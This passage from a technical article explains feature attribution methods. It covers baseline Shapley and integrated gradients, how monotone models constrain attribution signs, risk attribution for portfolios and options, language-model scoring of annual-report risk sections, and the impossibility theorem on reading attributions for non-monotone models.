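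For the constrained model, Chen calculated attributions for up to two late payments in each group. None had the wrong sign. For a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and none in the third group, baseline Shapley gave a smaller attribution per payment to the 90-day group than to the 60-to-89-day group. Integrated gradients ordered the two groups correctly. Chen expects more such reversals at higher counts, but one case in a small model does not show how often they would occur among borrowers.

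### When the output is a risk

A bank may want to explain how uncertain an outcome is, as well as its expected value. *Explaining Risks* adapts baseline Shapley for this purpose. It treats the features as random variables, such as the daily returns of different shares. The worth of a coalition S is the risk of f when the features in S vary and the others stay fixed at their baseline values. Risk could be measured by the standard deviation, or by the average loss on the worst 5% of days.

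A monotone f does not make this game monotone. If X has a standard normal distribution, the function X is increasing and −X is decreasing, but both have the same distribution and therefore the same risk, so the direction of f does not determine whether a feature adds risk. The paper therefore places its condition on the game. A feature's attribution is non-negative if letting that feature vary never lowers the risk, whichever other features are already varying.

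Hedging breaks this condition. When risk is measured by variance, this is the effect that gave x2 about −8% of the variance in the earlier example. The same can happen with standard deviation. Suppose a portfolio's return is X1 + X2, where X1 has a standard deviation of 1, X2 has one of 4, and the two are perfectly negatively correlated. The portfolio then has a standard deviation of 3. Asset 1 adds 1 to the risk if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.

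Asset 1's attribution becomes negative if we divide asset 2 into two equal holdings that move together. The portfolio has not changed, and the return still increases with every asset. But asset 1 adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second or third. It comes first a third of the time, so its attribution is −1/3.

When variance is the measure of risk, a feature can have a negative attribution even if the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two independent features, each either 0 or 1, with a baseline of 0. Feature 1 is 1 in 50% of cases and feature 2 is 1 in 90%. Feature 2 alone gives the output a variance of 0.09. But adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.0475, because the output is then almost always 1. Feature 2's attribution is the average of 0.09 and −0.2025, or about −0.056.

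*Explaining Risks* also proves that if combining assets in a portfolio never gives more risk than the sum of their separate risks, no asset's attribution exceeds its separate risk. The paper's example is a mix of Microsoft, Pfizer, Tesla, JP Morgan and Netflix shares chosen to minimise the average loss on the worst 5% of days in 2023. The separate risks, weighted by each asset's proportion of the portfolio, add up to about 0.033, but the portfolio's risk is 0.019. This upper limit explains why attributions shrink as diversification increases, but it does not rule out negative attributions.

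Another example is a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. In the standard pricing formula, the option's price rises with the asset's price and volatility and with the interest rate. The paper applied each day's market changes from 2008 to a one-month option on the S&P 500 share index. The option's price had a standard deviation of 19.6, of which the index accounted for 13.8, volatility for 5.7 and the interest rate for 0.1. All three attributions are positive, but monotonicity did not guarantee this. Volatility tends to rise when share prices fall, which partly offsets the fall in the option's price. A strong enough offset could have made volatility's attribution negative.

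### Words in a sentence

Words have no natural order, so Chen and Guo define monotonicity by comparing only the word in the text with its baseline replacement. Under their axiom of average individual monotonicity, a word's attribution must be zero or more if the model scores the text at least as high with that word as with its replacement, whatever fills the other positions. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because each marginal contribution is the difference between two such scores.

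Read literally, the condition is very demanding. For example, "strong" makes news about earnings better but news about a decline worse. Baseline Shapley needs the condition to hold only in contexts made from the phrases in the text and their replacements. With three phrases, there are four such contexts for each phrase. The scores used to compute the attribution are therefore enough to check whether the condition holds in those contexts.

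Chen and Guo give all the scores for a sentence about Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending. BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, estimated the probability that the text described a technology company. The probability was 0.24 for "a leading marketplace", 0.82 with "AI" added, 0.05 with "lending" added, and 0.56 with both. "Lending" lowers the probability by 0.19 without "AI" and by 0.26 with it, so its attribution is about −0.22. "AI" raises the probability with or without "lending", and its attribution is about 0.55.

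In a larger test, Chen and Guo explained the scores that ChatGPT-5.2 gave to the risk sections of companies' annual reports. Scores ran from 0 to 10, and each risk heading, with the text under it, counted as one feature. They computed baseline Shapley against an empty baseline in 30 runs and averaged the results. For Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the last before its collapse in March 2023, the total was 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of that, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risks for only 0.22. Wells Fargo also scored 10, but regulatory risks accounted for 2.11 of its total, which Chen and Guo connect to its fake-accounts scandal of 2016.

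The paper states that a heading describing real risks should always get a non-negative attribution, and that the axiom guarantees this. But the guarantee holds only if ChatGPT never lowers its score when another heading is added, and its instructions do not include such a rule. All the average attributions for the two banks were positive, which is consistent with this condition but does not prove it. The instructions require ChatGPT to use the full scale, which may be why both banks scored 10. ChatGPT may also have had information about Silicon Valley Bank's failure, so its scores are weak evidence that the method could have warned of the collapse.

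One attribution was negative, in an example about the shoe company Crocs. The baseline was the company's report for 2020, the input was its report for 2021, and ChatGPT scored the change in risk. The total was 5.33, with 2.80 from financial and accounting risks after an acquisition that left the company in debt. Economic risks received −0.70 because the threat from COVID-19 had eased. The new text under that heading described less risk than the old, so the axiom did not require a non-negative attribution.

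### Models not known to be monotone

When we do not know whether a model is monotone, the sign of an attribution can be a poor guide to how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that in the worst case it is no guide at all.

In their setting, a user sees only the attributions and must decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. Let p be the probability of a correct answer for the rising model that is hardest to recognise, and q the same probability for the hardest falling model. The theorem says that for any complete and linear rule, however the user interprets the attributions,

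p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. Neither requires any attributions.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The baseline, or at least some of them if there are several, must lie outside the small interval of interest around the input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include every function that behaves in the given way near the input and continues elsewhere in two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

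A function of one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Suppose f(z) = z for z between 0.9 and 1.1, and a straight line connects the point at 0.9 to some value c at 0. By completeness, the attribution is 1 − c, and c can be any number. If c = 3, the attribution is −2, although the function rises at the input. If instead f(z) = 2 − z near the input and c is still 3, the attribution is also −2, but the function falls at the input.

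Both functions decrease between 0 and 0.9, so neither can belong to a class of monotone models. In such a class, the rising function is at most 0.9 at the baseline, so its attribution is at least 0.1. The class therefore does not satisfy the theorem's second assumption. The user also does not have to guess the direction, since the output cannot decrease.

Even in a monotone model, an attribution may not show whether a feature has any effect near the input. When z moves from 0 to 1, its attribution is 1/2 for both z/2 and min(z, 1/2), but only z/2 is still rising at 1. A small attribution is more informative under baseline Shapley, because it limits how far the output can fall when the feature is moved back to its baseline. With n features, each comes last in a random ordering with probability 1/n. If the model is monotone and every feature is at or above its baseline, the feature's contributions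 in the other orderings cannot be negative, so the fall is at most n times the attribution.

In other models, positive and negative contributions can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that such a conclusion needs further support.

They also consider how often the attribution has the wrong sign for functions a·z^n − z, where n is at least 2 and a has a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the average of z^n over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1. They report that the attribution and the slope differ in sign in 25% to 50% of cases, but this requires a further condition, such as baselines that average zero. Without such a condition, the rate can be much lower. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the attribution is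 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time.

Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 examples. To find the true direction of a feature's effect, they varied it by up to 10% of its range on either side of the input and compared the average outputs above and below. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction little better than chance in almost every case. Slopes at the input and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

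Part of this failure may come from the experiment's rule for interpreting attributions. Under that rule, an attribution above some threshold meant that the output would rise with the feature, whether the feature was above or below its baseline value. But even in a linear model with a positive coefficient, a feature below its baseline gets a negative attribution, and many features are below baseline when the baseline is the data's average. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which no feature can be below. Dividing each attribution by the feature's signed change from its baseline would have removed this source of error. This does not affect the theorem, which holds however the user interprets the attributions.

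Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. Two evaluations are enough to learn whether a particular increase in a feature would raise the output, but checking a whole region takes many more. Their example is a model with ten features whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 evaluations give an over 90% probability of detecting a change of more than 1% in the output caused by changes of up to 5% in the features.

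### What a negative attribution proves

The impossibility theorem concerns behaviour near the input, but a negative attribution can still show that the function decreases somewhere between the baseline and the input. As in cost sharing, a monotone path method cannot give a negative attribution to a feature above its baseline value if the slope in that feature is never negative along the path. A negative attribution to a feature above its baseline value therefore means that the slope in that feature is negative somewhere on the path, which stays inside the box between baseline and input.

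The same holds for an average of monotone path methods, because an average can be negative only if at least one path gives a negative attribution. For a feature below its baseline value, the signs reverse, so a positive attribution proves that the function decreases somewhere.

The calculation behind a negative attribution can show where the function falls, though the attribution alone cannot. With baseline Shapley, at least one marginal contribution must be negative, which identifies two points that differ only in feature i, with the lower output at the higher value. With integrated gradients, software usually averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line. If this average is negative, at least one of the slopes is too, so even the approximate attribution proves that the function falls somewhere, as long as the software calculates the slopes correctly.

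A feature can have a negative attribution even where the function is increasing. For z² − 4z, with baseline 0 and input 3, the attribution is −3, but the slope at 3 is 2. Someone who lowered the feature to 2.5 because its attribution was negative, expecting the output to rise, would instead reduce it from −3 to −3.75.

For features that only take whole values, integrated gradients can reveal a fall that no real case would ever show. Suppose x1 and x2 each count missed payments of a different kind, and let

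f = x1·x2 − 3·x1(1 − x1)(1 − 2x2)

When each count is 0 or 1, the second term is zero and f equals x1·x2, which never falls as either count rises. For the change from (0,0) to (1,1), baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, while integrated gradients gives −1/2 to x1 and 3/2 to x2. The attribution to x1 is negative because f falls in x1 along parts of the line between those points, where both counts are fractions. This correctly describes the function but is irrelevant to any borrower, because borrowers have whole-number counts. Chen also notes that integrated gradients relies on values with no practical meaning when features are counts.

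A positive attribution does not prove that the function is increasing, as Chen's unconstrained network showed when the predicted risk fell by 0.015. Testing many inputs against the same baseline does not solve the problem. With a baseline of 0, the function z(3 − z) has a non-negative attribution at every input from 0 to 3, but it falls from 1.5 onwards. A valid test would compare every pair of points that differ only in feature i. If unchanged features get zero, completeness then gives feature i the whole difference in output, so the attribution rule adds nothing to comparing the outputs directly.

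We can infer more if we know how much the slope can vary. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that when a function has little curvature, attributions that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy stay close to the slope at the input times the change in the feature. The proof also assumes that a small change in the function's values causes only a small change in the attributions. Baseline Shapley meets this condition, but integrated gradients does not. For example, sin(N(x1 − x2)) stays between −1 and 1, but integrated gradients from (0,0) to (1,1) gives feature 1 an attribution of N.

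A simpler argument works for monotone path methods, including integrated gradients. A feature's per-unit attribution lies between its lowest and highest slopes in the box, and so does its slope at the input. If the slope varies by at most K in the box, the per-unit attribution and the slope at the input differ by at most K. The function is therefore rising at the input if the per-unit attribution is above K, and falling if it is below −K. For z(3 − z) at the input 2, the slope goes from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so K is 4. The per-unit attribution is only 1, which is too small to show whether the function is rising or falling at the input.
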